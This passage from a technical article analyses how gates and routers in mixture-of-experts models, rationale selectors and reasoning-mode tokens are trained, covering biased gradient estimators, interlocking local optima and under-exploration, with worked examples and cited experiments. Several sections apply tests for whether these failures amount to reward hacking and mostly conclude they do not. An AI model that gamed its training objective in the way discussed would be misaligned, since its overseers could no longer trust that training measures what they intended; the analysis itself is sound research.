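A positive slope means A should become less likely, so on average back-propagation moves the sampling gate in the right direction, but at about a third of the correct strength. The true slope is 1 − 2.25*p*², which turns negative once *p* exceeds two-thirds. If the gate happens to pick A several times in a row, the updates can carry it past that point, and then even following the exact gradient leads to A.

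### REINFORCE, straight-through and Gumbel-softmax

Estimators of the missing part differ in bias and variance. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true gradient. Its variance measures how widely its estimates scatter around that average.

REINFORCE gives an unbiased gradient estimate by running one sampled component and multiplying the loss by the gradient of the logarithm of that component's probability. In the example, the estimate is 0.49 / 0.6 = +0.82 when A runs and −0.36 / 0.4 = −0.90 when B runs. Their probability-weighted average is the correct 0.13, but each estimate is more than six times too large in magnitude, and the estimates from B have the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline from the loss reduces the variance without changing the average. With the expected loss of 0.438 as the baseline, the estimates become +0.09 and +0.20. In practice the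 baseline is also an estimate, and other randomness in the network adds noise.

The straight-through estimator treats the hard choice as if it were a smooth function during the backward pass. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* that this is a first-order approximation. It takes the slope of the loss at the chosen option and extends it in a straight line to predict the loss at the others. In the example, the estimator gives +0.14 when A runs and +0.12 when B runs, averaging 0.132, with tiny scatter and bias.

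The bias can be much worse if the loss curves between the options. Suppose the target is still 1 but A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 1.3, with no scaling by probability. A's loss is 0.01 and B's is 0.09, so the gate should always pick A. At A's output, however, the loss falls as the output rises, so extrapolating in a straight line to B's output gives a lower loss for B than for A. A gate trained with this estimator settles at a 75% probability of picking A, where its expected loss is 0.03.

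Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores, drawn from a distribution that makes each option come out highest with exactly its own probability. The method then replaces the hard pick with a soft blend, whose sharpness depends on a number called the temperature. A low temperature makes the blend nearly hard, so the bias is small. But the slope is then close to zero for most draws of the noise and very large for a few, which raises the variance. A common version uses the hard choice in the forward pass and the slope of the soft blend in the backward pass.

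Liu, Dong and colleagues also propose ReinMax, which averages the slopes at both ends of the line. They compared the estimators on a network that learns to generate images of digits. Over six settings, the average training loss was 116.7 with straight-through, 105.2 with the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax, and 103.2 with ReinMax. Unbiased methods such as REINFORCE performed best on simpler problems with large batches and few choices, where averaging removes most of their noise.

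| | Bias | Variance | Components that must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | High | One |
| Straight-through | Depends on the curvature of the loss | Low | All |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through version | Smaller at low temperature | Higher at low temperature | All |

Estimating the gate's gradient is therefore difficult in language models with many experts, because the low-variance estimators need every expert's output and the one that needs only a single output is noisy.

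### Experiments with better router gradients

Liu, Gao and Chen's SparseMixer avoids this by comparing each expert with an output of zero instead of with the other experts. In the example, an output of zero has a loss of 1, which A lowers by 0.51 and B by 0.64. The difference is the missing 0.13. SparseMixer estimates each reduction from one expert alone, using the slope of the loss halfway between zero and the expert's output. The estimate is exact for a squared loss. Using the slope at the full output instead gives reductions of 0.42 and 0.48, a difference of 0.06, which back-propagation already computes. So a conventional router that samples has a crude estimate of the part it drops.

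The halfway slope requires halving the layer's output during training, which disturbs the experts, so SparseMixer uses it only when the sampled expert is not the one the router scores highest. Liu and colleagues tested the method on English-to-German translation and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. A model of the same design without experts scored 28.33.

| Number of experts | Conventional router | SparseMixer |
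|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.17 | 28.72 |
| 4 | 28.05 | 28.61 |
| 6 | 27.96 | 28.32 |
| 8 | 27.99 | 28.12 |
| 16 | 27.81 | 28.08 |

SparseMixer also reached the same training loss with 40% to 50% fewer updates, with no measurable increase in time per update. The gains in BLEU are modest, and smaller with many experts. They don't come from the estimator alone, since the method also changes how the router samples and adds a learned scale to the experts' outputs. When Liu and colleagues removed the scale and then the halfway slope, each removal made training worse, so the estimator probably accounts for part of the gains.

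Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GRIN*, tested a successor estimator on a larger scale. They trained two language models with 16 experts on 2.5 trillion tokens, one with a conventional router and one with the new estimator. The conventional router did better for the first half a trillion tokens, and the new one did better later. They suspect that the new estimator's random sampling slows early training, and they warn that it also makes the two training losses hard to compare. They then used the method for a model with 42 billion parameters, of which 6.6 billion run at a time. It did about as well as a 14-billion-parameter model without experts trained on the same data, but that comparison measures the value of experts more than the value of the estimator.

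A small experiment in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation with Balanced Assignments for Mixtures of Experts* (Kool, Maddison and Mnih, 2021) is a cleaner test of bias. The target function consists of two straight lines, which two linear experts can fit perfectly if the gate splits the data unevenly. Each expert could handle at most half of a batch. REINFORCE solved the task when it skipped the surplus inputs and corrected for the omission. Conventional gating succeeded only with a balancing loss, balanced sampling and a similar correction, even though the right split is unbalanced. The study's main experiment is therefore evidence that REINFORCE-style estimators can work in mixtures of experts, although Liu, Gao and Chen cite the study as evidence that they fail. However, the experiment used only 100 data points and two experts, and unbiased estimators do well on such simple problems.

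Another approach is to make the gradient exact. A model can run every expert and average their outputs, weighted by the gate's probabilities, but this makes back-propagation dense and requires more computation. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, reduced the computation by averaging the experts' parameters and running the single merged expert. They fine-tuned a language model on eight language tasks and an image model on pictures in six styles. For comparison, they also assigned experts by hand, mostly one to each task or style.

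Every router trained with a gradient estimator did worse than the hand-made assignment on images, though the best of them, REINFORCE, beat it on language. Many of these routers sent nearly everything to one expert. Merging beat the hand-made assignment by 2.7% on language and 0.6% on images. Running every expert did about as well as merging on language and slightly better on images.

Muqeeth and colleagues suspect that poor gradient estimates cause the weak results of learned routing. Their evidence is consistent with this, but merging the experts also lets every expert learn from every input, so exact gradients may not explain the whole gain. Merging once per token would take about as much computation as running every expert, so it has to happen once per text or image. This makes it unsuitable for the usual kind of language-model router.

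Dense methods have since reached larger models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) cites DenseMixer, a 2025 method meant to give routers a more precise gradient after pre-training. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters and uses a sparse form of straight-through. It runs only the usual top experts, but the backward pass computes gradients as if their weights came from a softmax over all experts. Every expert's score therefore gets a gradient on every token, whereas in a standard router the experts left out get none.

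That gradient still contains no information about what the unselected experts would have produced. With $S$ for the selected set, $\tau$ for the temperature, $z_j$ for the score of an unselected expert and $\hat p_i$ for the weight of a selected one, the formula in *Intern-S1-Pro* implies

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = -\frac{p_j}{\tau} \sum_{i \in S} p_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat p_i}.$$

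The sum is the same for every unselected expert, so their scores all rise or fall together, by amounts that depend on their current probabilities. If A ran in the worked example, the update would lower B's score even though B is exact. The laboratory reports no comparison with an ordinary router, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change helped.

### Long or short reasoning

In the model of Fang and colleagues, a single control token chooses between long and short reasoning. This is also a hard choice, and they train it with GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE. For each question, the model writes several replies, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes the tokens of replies with a positive advantage more likely. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in a reply, so when $T$ tokens follow the control token, the control token gets a weight of $1/(T+1)$.

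Fang and colleagues point out that this makes the signal on the control token weaker than the signal on the rest of the reply, and weaker for long replies than for short ones. They report that ordinary GRPO soon collapsed to one mode, which they attribute to these two imbalances.

Working out the expected update for one question shows what the weights can and can't do. Let $p$ be the probability of long reasoning, and assume that each mode has a fixed reward $r$ and a fixed length, so that its weight $w$ is fixed too. Assume also that the baseline is exact, $b = p\, r_{\text{long}} + (1-p)\, r_{\text{short}}$, and leave out GRPO's limits on how far the model may move. The advantage of a long reply is then $(1-p)(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}})$, and that of a short one is $-p\,(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}})$. Raising the score for long reasoning changes $\log p$ at a rate of $1-p$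 and $\log(1-p)$ at a rate of $-p$. Averaging over the two modes gives

$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}})\,\big[\,w_{\text{long}}(1-p) + w_{\text{short}}\, p\,\big].$$

The bracket is always positive, so the update favours whichever mode has the higher reward. For a single question, the length weights affect only the speed of the update. With a long reply of 5,675 tokens and a short one of 721, for example, a gate that nearly always answers briefly would move towards long reasoning about eight times more slowly than a gate that nearly always reasons at length would move towards brief answers.

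The direction can change when one gate handles questions with replies of different lengths. Fang and colleagues report lengths and accuracies for a long-reasoning model and a short-answering model of the same size. The table combines these figures with the reward from the same paper, assuming 0.8 for a correct long answer and 1 for a correct short one.

| | Tokens, long / short | Accuracy, long / short | Reward advantage of long | Bracket at *p* = 0.5 |
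|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 1,919 / 447 | 83.5% / 85.7% | −0.21 | 0.0014 |
| Competition problems (AIME) | 18,063 / 1,128 | 28.0% / 11.3% | +0.28 | 0.0005 |

Suppose half the questions are of each kind and the gate can't tell them apart. The average reward is then about 0.03 higher for long reasoning. But the arithmetic questions have shorter replies, so they count almost three times as much in the update, which moves the gate towards short answers. This happens at every value of *p*, so training would end with short answers only.

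A real gate can read the question, so the tilt would normally be weaker. The calculation shows how a collapse could happen, but it doesn't establish that the one Fang and colleagues saw happened this way. It also assumes fixed lengths. If wrong long answers tend to run longer than right ones, the weights shrink the penalties for the wrong ones, which can tilt the gate towards long reasoning even on a single question.

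Fang and colleagues give the control token a constant weight of 1/1000, whatever the length of the reply, which removes the uneven weighting between questions. The change weakens the signal for a 447-token reply, where the token previously had a weight of 1/448. This suggests that the uneven weights did more harm than the weak signal, although the researchers note that a larger constant also speeds up learning of the mode.

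### Following a different objective, or none

A biased update sometimes lowers a different objective from the one the designers wrote down. The mathematical test for this is whether the update rule's cross-derivatives match, since the rule is the gradient of some function only if they do. They match when the effect of parameter 1 on the update of parameter 2 equals the effect of parameter 2 on the update of parameter 1.

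The length-weighted update passes this test as long as the replies themselves don't change. On average, it raises

$$\sum_x \big(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}}\big)\Big[w_{\text{long}}\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}p^2\big) + w_{\text{short}}\,\tfrac{1}{2}p^2\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the questions $x$ and every quantity in it depends on $x$. The true objective would have only $p$ in place of the large bracket. Training therefore behaves as if the designers had decided to care more about questions with short replies, a decision that nobody made.

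The conventional router update also passes if the experts are frozen. For the sampling gate in the worked example, the update lowers ½*p*² − ½*p*³. This function is zero when the gate always picks A, where the true loss is 0.25, and also when it always picks B, where the true loss is 0.

The result is different when A can learn as well. Call A's output *a*. At *p* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the slope that training uses for the gate changes by −0.48 per unit of *a*, while the slope it uses for *a* changes by −1.32 per unit of *p*. These two rates would be equal if both slopes came from the gradient of one smooth function. The gate and A's output therefore follow different objectives, and no single objective describes their joint movement. The program still computes one loss for both, but because training drops part of the gate's gradient, the two are no longer playing a common-interest game.

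Noise in the gradient estimate does not by itself bias the gate's updates away from the shared objective. REINFORCE may move the gate the wrong way on many individual steps, but its average update follows that objective.

### Applying the four tests

Test 1 gives a doubtful result for a conventional router. Training computes no score other than the shared loss, though when the experts are frozen, one can derive a function that the updates implicitly lower. Even if that function counts as a signal, the gate in the worked example fails test 3, because moving to A or to B also lowers the shared loss. The harm is that the gate may stop at a loss of 0.25 when it could have reached 0. A better gradient estimate for the same loss would fix this, so test 4 also counts against calling it reward hacking.

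The straight-through gate that settles at 75% is closer. If it starts out always picking A, training raises its loss from 0.01 to 0.03 while improving the function it implicitly follows. But switching to REINFORCE would remove the problem without changing the loss, so the gate still fails test 4.

Length weighting comes closest. Its implicit objective uses the same rewards as the real one, which makes it a reasonable proxy. In the example with two kinds of question, a gate that always answers briefly maximises the implicit objective, but moving there from an even split lowers the average reward by about 0.016. The result of test 4 depends on what one counts as the objective. Fang and colleagues changed only how the update weights the rewards, which looks like a repair to the optimiser. But if the length-weighted sum is the objective, a better optimiser would make the gate collapse sooner.

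## Local optima of joint training

Even if designers add nothing to the loss and training computes every gradient exactly, the gate and the components can settle in a local optimum if premise 3 is false. Lowering the loss from there may require a large change to both.

### Why one payoff is not enough

In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner (1972) studied teams whose members all receive the same payoff, as a gate and its components do. They distinguished a team's best plan from a plan that no member can improve by changing only their own part. The two are the same if the payoff is a smooth, concave function of all the decisions together, but a neural network's loss usually doesn't have such a simple shape.

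*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses an example called the climbing game. Two players each pick a number from 1 to 3 at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Column player picks 1 | Column player picks 2 | Column player picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player picks 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row player picks 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
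| Row player picks 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A player who has no idea what the other will do should pick 3, which has the highest average payoff and no large penalty. If both do this, they get 5. The row player can then gain by switching to 2, for a payoff of 6, and the column player can follow, for a payoff of 7. They stop there, because a player who switches to 1 alone brings the payoff down to −30. They are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, even though both would prefer 11.

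### How a selector and a predictor lock each other in

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* describes the same trap for the selector and predictor introduced earlier. Suppose a text has two sentences, and the first says more about the correct label. The payoffs are losses with a minus sign:

| | Predictor fits sentence 1 | Predictor fits sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
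| Selector picks sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is −1, but a selector that happens to start with sentence 2 can get stuck at −2:

1. The predictor trains only on sentence 2 and becomes fairly good at using it.
2. It gets no practice with sentence 1, so when the selector tries that sentence, the loss is 10 instead of 2.
3. The selector's update therefore makes sentence 2 more likely.
4. The predictor now sees sentence 1 even less often.

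This is called interlocking. Changing only the predictor doesn't help, because the payoff falls to −20 if the selector keeps picking sentence 2. Changing both partway doesn't help either. If each independently switches to sentence 1 half the time, the average payoff is −8.25. The predictor gains by fitting sentence 1 only when the selector picks it more than two-thirds of the time.

### The concavity theorem

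In the table, the predictor has to fit one sentence or the other. The paper's theorem covers predictors in general. Let $L(\pi, f)$ be the average loss with selection policy $\pi$ and predictor $f$, and let $L^*(\pi) = \min_f L(\pi, f)$ be the loss after the predictor has adapted fully to that policy. The theorem states that $L^*$ is concave in $\pi$. For any two policies and any $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

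$$L^*\big(\beta \pi_1 + (1-\beta)\pi_2\big) \ \geq\ \beta L^*(\pi_1) + (1-\beta) L^*(\pi_2).$$

The proof starts with a fixed predictor. Its average loss is the probability-weighted sum of the losses for each possible selection, so it is linear in the selection probabilities. Mixing two policies therefore mixes their losses in the same proportions. But a single predictor fitted to the whole mixture can't have a lower loss on either policy than a predictor fitted to that policy alone.

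In the payoff table, if the selector picks sentence 1 with probability $q$, a predictor that fits sentence 2 has an average loss of $2 + 8q$, and one that fits sentence 1 has an average loss of $20 - 19q$. $L^*$ is the lower of the two lines. It rises from 2 at $q = 0$ to about 7.3 at $q = 2/3$, then falls to 1 at $q = 1$. Both ends are local minima, so a selector that moves in small steps from $q = 0$ has to pass through higher losses to reach the lower minimum at $q = 1$. With more sentences, the ends become corners, which are policies that always make the same choice for a given text.

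Concavity allows bad corners but doesn't guarantee them, since a sloped straight line is also concave and its only minimum is at one end. How hard it is to leave a bad corner depends on the predictor. Suppose a more flexible predictor could learn both sentences at once, with a loss of 1.2 on sentence 1 and 2.1 on sentence 2. Its average loss is $2.1 - 0.9q$. $L^*$ would then rise only from 2 to 2.09 before starting to fall when the selector picked sentence 1 about 1% of the time.

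The theorem also assumes that the predictor adapts fully after every change of policy. In practice, adapting takes time, and until the predictor has trained on sentence 1, it may do badly on it even if it could learn it easily. This delay can trap a selector even where $L^*$ has hardly any barrier.

### Experiments on beer reviews

A2R, a proposed remedy, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text, with each sentence weighted by the selector's probability of picking it. The second predictor therefore gets some training on any sentence with a noticeable probability. The selector learns from this predictor's loss and from a penalty on disagreement between the two predictors. Under certain conditions, the loss of a weighted blend is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

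To test this, the researchers deliberately created interlocking using beer reviews. The task was to predict a reviewer's opinion of the beer's aroma or palate from one sentence. The first sentence usually describes appearance and was the right choice in at most 0.5% of the test reviews. Before joint training, the researchers trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data.

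| Opinion and passes | First sentence picked, standard training | First sentence picked, A2R | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 14.5% | 10.4% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Aroma, 15 | 31.2% | 35.7% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| Aroma, 20 | 80.5% | 41.5% | 76.8% | 80.0% |
| Palate, 10 | 63.9% | 27.5% | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| Palate, 15 | 83.1% | 58.0% | 77.1% | 80.9% |
| Palate, 20 | 100.0% | 97.0% | 75.6% | 76.7% |

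Without the bad start, the standard method reached 84.2% on aroma and 83.8% on palate, so the worst cases lowered its scores by 7 to 8 percentage points. Interlocking may not explain the whole drop. In the hardest palate case, a version of A2R trained only on the weighted blend also picked the first sentence 97% of the time, although in theory it should not interlock. The researchers suspect that the long pretraining had left the predictor with gradients too small to learn from.

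In a second experiment, the researchers gave the first sentence an easy clue by putting a comma or a full stop in front of it that matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. On palate, the standard selector picked the first sentence in every test review when the match rate was 75% or 80%. Its accuracy at those rates was 80.0% and 82.0%, compared with 82.8% and 83.6% for A2R. The selector therefore got trapped even though the predictor had not been pretrained on the wrong sentence.

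On the ordinary reviews, without any interference, A2R's selections overlapped much more with the passages people had marked. On palate, the F1 score for this overlap rose from 51.0 to 58.0, but accuracy rose only from 83.8% to 84.0%. Interlocking may have made the explanations worse here, but it did little harm to performance on the objective that the selector and predictor shared.

### Later attempts at a cure

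Li, Antognini and Faltings (2022), in *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification*, split training into three stages. They first trained the selector and predictor together, then froze the predictor and trained a new selector, and finally froze that selector and trained the predictor again. They trained the new selector on a different loss, which rewards picking clearly different passages for different aspects of a beer. They argue that reusing the first loss would make interlocking worse, because a frozen predictor can't adapt to a better selection.

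When the selected passages were short, the average F1 score rose from 34.4 to 46.5, while accuracy barely changed, from 90.9% to 90.6%. With longer passages, the F1 score rose from 42.4 to 45.6, but training on the new loss alone, without labels, gave 45.0. Most of that gain may therefore have come from the new loss rather than from escaping a local optimum.

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, trained the selector with a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent. They kept a population of selectors and trained a fresh predictor for each one. They scored every pair on accuracy and on how short and connected its selections were, and built new selectors by combining and randomly altering the better ones. This comes close to measuring $L^*$ directly, because no selector is scored with a predictor trained for another.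 The loss can still have poor local optima, but the search can jump from one to another.

On short social media posts that people had labelled for hate speech, this method's selections had an F1 score of 42.6, compared with 36.2 for the best of four competitors. When the researchers included one badly trained selector in the starting population, the method still scored 42.8 after a longer search. Two of the competitors fell from about 30 to 7 and 14 when they started from a bad selector.

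However, the method classified the posts slightly worse than its competitors, and one run took about 78 minutes instead of 4. It would be hard to scale because every candidate needs its own trained predictor. Like the three-stage method, it improved the choice of words but not the classification.

### Separate losses for the gate and the experts

Joint training can also get stuck when the model is a mixture of experts. In *Learning in Gated Neural Networks*, Makkuva, Kannan and colleagues (2020) generated data from a known mixture of three linear experts, so they could check whether training recovered the right gate and experts. Two standard methods of joint training both got stuck in local optima. One was gradient descent on the squared error of the blended output. The other was expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating which expert produced each example and refitting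 the gate and experts to those estimates.

Their alternative gives the experts and the gate different losses. The experts' loss uses fourth-order statistics of the inputs and outputs, chosen to remove the gate's parameters from the problem. Makkuva and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this loss has no bad local minima. They then freeze the experts and train the gate to make the observed outputs as probable as possible. If there is little noise, one can nearly tell from each output which expert produced it, so the gate only has to learn an ordinary classification task. In a 2019 paper, the same four researchers had also recovered the experts before the gate, but with specially built algorithms instead of gradient descent.

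The new method recovered the experts in all five trials and had a much lower gate error than joint training. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs and expert parameters at right angles to the gate's, but the method still worked in small tests that relaxed each assumption. These are toy problems with ten-dimensional inputs, but they are a direct counterexample to the idea that a shared loss keeps a gate aligned, because training on the shared loss produced the wrong gate even though separate losses led to the right one.

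Training the parts separately can also fail. Farhat, Shili and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Specialize*, analyse a problem in which the inputs fall into several regions, each with its own linear rule. They train the experts under a frozen random gate, then freeze the experts and train the gate. They prove that the expected loss stays above a fixed constant, although a perfect gate with perfect experts would have zero loss. Under the random gate, each expert is trained on inputs from many regions and learns a blend of their rules, so there are no specialists for the gate to select when it is trained.

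Farhat and colleagues conclude that joint training is necessary, but their theorem rules out only one way of training the experts and the gate separately. Makkuva and colleagues also train the experts first, but with a loss that doesn't depend on a gate, so a bad gate can't spoil what the experts learn.

### When joint training provably works

Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, show that extra experts can keep joint training from getting stuck at a poor local optimum. In their model, the inputs form $m$ clusters, each with its own linear rule, and the gate has one centre for each expert. They train the gate and experts jointly with a gradient version of EM, which they show is the same as gradient descent on the model's mismatch with the data. With roughly $m \log m$ experts, training reaches almost any desired accuracy in polynomially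 many steps.

The extra experts matter because each gate centre starts at a random data point. If there are ten equally common clusters, the chance that every cluster gets a centre is about 1 in 2,800 with ten experts and about 95% with 50. If a cluster starts without a nearby centre, a distant centre may never reach it. In the experiments, widely separated clusters were harder to learn than close ones when there were few spare experts.

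The guarantee assumes unlimited data, linear experts and clusters that are far apart. It also assumes that the experts start from a least-squares fit that already puts them close to the right rules, though Candocia and colleagues found that random starting experts did nearly as well in practice. With 10,000 data points, success also depended on having about $m \log m$ experts for $m$ clusters, and it was rare when there were many clusters and only as many experts. Nobody knows how many clusters a language contains in this sense, so the result can't show whether a large language model has enough experts.

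Their experiments also suggest that balancing does not always help training avoid bad optima. With 16 experts and no penalty for uneven use, training succeeded in every run when the clusters were equally common and in 85% of runs when they were not. A weak penalty made no difference, while a strong one reduced both rates to between 25% and 45%.

The kind of expert also matters. In an experiment with four clusters, Chen and colleagues found that a mixture of linear experts could represent a perfect solution but didn't learn it, whereas a mixture of non-linear experts did. Their router ran only one expert per input, so a poor gradient estimate or a lack of data on the other experts might also have contributed to the failure.

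### A generalist that leaves nothing to choose

Someone who examines only the gate can miss such a failure. In the toy system with a generalist A (loss 0.25) and an untrained B (loss 1.0), the gate always picks A and has no conditional regret, but the joint regret is 0.15 because a pair of specialists could reach a loss of 0.10.

Changing one part at a time doesn't lower the loss. If the gate sent every type 2 input to B, the average loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.40. If A specialised in type 1 while the gate still sent it every input, its loss on type 2 would rise. As long as the gate sends B no inputs, changing B doesn't affect the loss, so B gets no gradient.

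That last fact also suggests a way out, which is to train B separately on type 2 inputs. This wouldn't make the system worse in the meantime, and once B's loss on those inputs fell below 0.25, the gate's gradient would favour B and A could begin to specialise. The system can therefore reach a lower loss without passing through a higher one, but gradient descent has no slope to follow in that direction. The trap in the payoff table is harder to leave, because that predictor has to get worse at one sentence to fit the other.

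### Failing together is not gaming

None of these failures passes test 1 for reward hacking, because training scores the gate only on the objective it shares with the components, and the gate does badly on that objective. In the toy system, the gate and the components would both do better at 0.10, and neither has a separate score that is high because the shared one is low.

In the punctuation experiment, the selector relied on a crude clue. Picking the relevant sentence would have predicted the labels better, so the selector failed on the shared objective too. Training did not score it separately on the clue, although relying on the clue makes this case look more like a hack.

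Test 4 needs care because several of the repairs change the loss. Makkuva and colleagues gave the gate and the experts separate losses, and A2R trains the selector partly on another predictor's error. These changes help training reach a solution that already scored better on the original objective. A better optimiser could reach that solution without them. In the payoff table, an optimiser that tried changing both players' choices at once would move from −2 to −1 with the payoffs unchanged.

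## Too little exploration of the alternatives

A gate can also miss an improvement that only requires choosing a different component, without changing any of them. This can happen when premise 4 is false and training hardly ever runs the better component on the inputs where it would help.

### Routing as a bandit problem

A gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", learns about a machine's payouts only by playing it. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record will never return to the best machine if it happens to pay nothing on the first try. Exploration, which means playing machines that currently look worse, costs money but can correct such mistakes. In a contextual bandit problem, the best machine depends on information the gambler gets before each choice.

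*Switch Transformers* (2021) compares routing to a contextual bandit problem. The router receives a token's representation and picks an expert, but it gets "no counterfactual information" about how another expert would have done. Always picking the highest-scoring expert is like always playing the slot machine with the best record. According to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), Shazeer and colleagues conjectured that a router has to run at least two experts per token so that training can compare them on the same example. Later models did well with only one expert per token.

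### Why unselected experts get no gradient

A short derivation shows what a router can learn from the experts it runs. As before, $S$ is the set of selected experts, $g_i$ their weights, $s_i$ their scores and $h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x)$ the layer's output. The weights sum to one, so raising one expert's score raises its own weight and lowers the others:

$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial s_j} = g_i\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - g_j\big) \quad \text{for } i, j \in S.$$

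Multiplying each of these slopes by the matching expert's output and adding them up gives $\partial h / \partial s_j = g_j (E_j(x) - h)$. With $C$ for the loss on the token, the chain rule then gives the formula that Yoon and colleagues derive:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_h C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - h\big) & \text{if } j \in S, \\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin S. \end{cases}$$

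*Router Drift Control* (2026) reaches the same result. An expert's score rises if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would lower the loss. For an expert outside $S$, a small change in the score doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero however good the expert is.

Suppose a layer runs two of three experts with equal weights. The correct output is 1, the two selected experts output 0.2 and 0.6, and the third would output 1. The layer outputs 0.4, so the squared loss is 0.36. The slope of the loss with respect to the gate's score before the softmax is +0.12 for the first expert, −0.12 for the second, and 0 for the third. Training therefore shifts weight from the first expert to the second and leaves the third expert's score unchanged.

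If the worst selected expert's score falls far enough, the unselected expert with the highest score replaces it. So a router that runs several experts can try new ones by elimination. But with over a hundred unselected experts, the replacement may not be a good one. Elimination also stops once the selected experts are about equally useful, even if an unselected one would be much better.

With a single selected expert, the weight is always 1 and the layer's output is that expert's output, so $E_j(x) - h = 0$. The prediction loss then gives the router no gradient at all from that layer's choice. Designers who run one expert per token avoid this with the earlier remedy of multiplying its output by its gate probability, which they compute over all the experts. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, use this weighting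 for the same reason. If expert $i$ runs with probability $p_i$, the slopes become

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\, \nabla_h C \cdot E_i(x), \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = -p_i p_j\, \nabla_h C \cdot E_i(x) \ \text{ for } j \neq i.$$

Every expert's score now has a gradient, but if expert $j$ did not run, the formula for its gradient does not include its output $E_j(x)$. An update can therefore still lower the score of a better expert, as in the earlier example with an exact B.

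### How early luck becomes permanent

The gate's choices also affect how the components train, which is how unbalanced routers come to overuse a few experts. *Robust Experts* (2025), a study of image classifiers, traces some experts' initial advantage to random starting weights and random batches of data, which favour them before the first update and can leave others without any gradient. Chen and colleagues add that experts can amplify a router's early mistakes because they train on the inputs it wrongly sent them.

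Suppose A and B both start with a loss of 1.0 on type 2 inputs, and each input reduces the loss of the component that handles it by 10% of its current value. The gate picks A for the first input by chance, then always picks the component with the lower loss. After 20 inputs, A's loss is 0.12 and B's is still 1.0. This does no harm if B could only have done as well as A, but if B would eventually have done much better, the system is in a local optimum with no conditional regret, like the generalist A and untrained B in the last section.

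Too little exploration is a different problem because the better component already exists. Suppose the gate has always sent type 2 inputs to A, whose loss on them is 1.0. Meanwhile, training on similar inputs has lowered B's loss on type 2 to 0.1. *Router Drift Control* explains how this is possible: an expert that a router leaves out on one token may still get gradients from other tokens. The conditional regret is now 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and it persists only because training never runs B on type 2.

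Researchers can tell the two failures apart by freezing the components and running B on some type 2 inputs. B's loss is lower than A's in the exploration deficit and higher in the local optimum, where B needs training before it is worth picking. An exploration deficit would produce the gaps that Yoon and colleagues measured on fragile tokens, but so would hindsight.

A system can work well even when some of its experts go unused. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the data had only four clusters, and each of the eight experts started with about 2,000 examples. By the end, four experts had nearly 4,000 each and the other four had none, but the system classified every test example correctly.

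Their proof that joint training can succeed depends on early exploration. The router's weights start at zero and random noise determines which expert runs, so every expert gets about the same number of inputs at first. The experts specialise during this stage, and the router learns which to pick only afterwards. The rescaled gradients let an expert with few inputs learn as fast as one with many.

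### Options that lock onto their first success

The most detailed experiment on this kind of lock-in comes from reinforcement learning. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) studies the option-critic method of Bacon and colleagues in a grid world of four rooms, where an agent must reach a doorway from any of 103 other cells. In each cell, an option's policy has a score for each of four moves. If a move seems better than the option's average, training raises its score in proportion to that advantage.

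The method's original settings make this step very large. A learning rate of 0.25 and a temperature of 0.001 multiply every advantage by 250 before it affects the probabilities. If the four moves start out equally likely, an advantage of 0.008 raises a move's probability to about 0.71, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 0.999. After that, the policy almost never tries the other moves in that cell, and further updates to the chosen move are close to zero. The move the policy settles on is nearly arbitrary, because training has just begun and the estimates behind the first advantage are poor.

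Liu and Jing call the result "policy necrosis". An option is necrotic in a cell if it has committed to a move there that no optimal policy would make. To test whether too little exploration caused this, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes and then copied each one, including the state of its random number generator. One copy continued as before. The other made a random move 10% of the time inside its options, but kept the same reward and learning rule. After another 500 episodes, they removed the random moves and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000. They repeated this with 350 random seeds and averaged over five levels and kinds of random disturbance to the agent's movement.

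| Number of options | Expected steps without exploration | Expected steps with exploration | Seeds in which exploration helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 of 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 of 350 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 of 350 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 of 350 |

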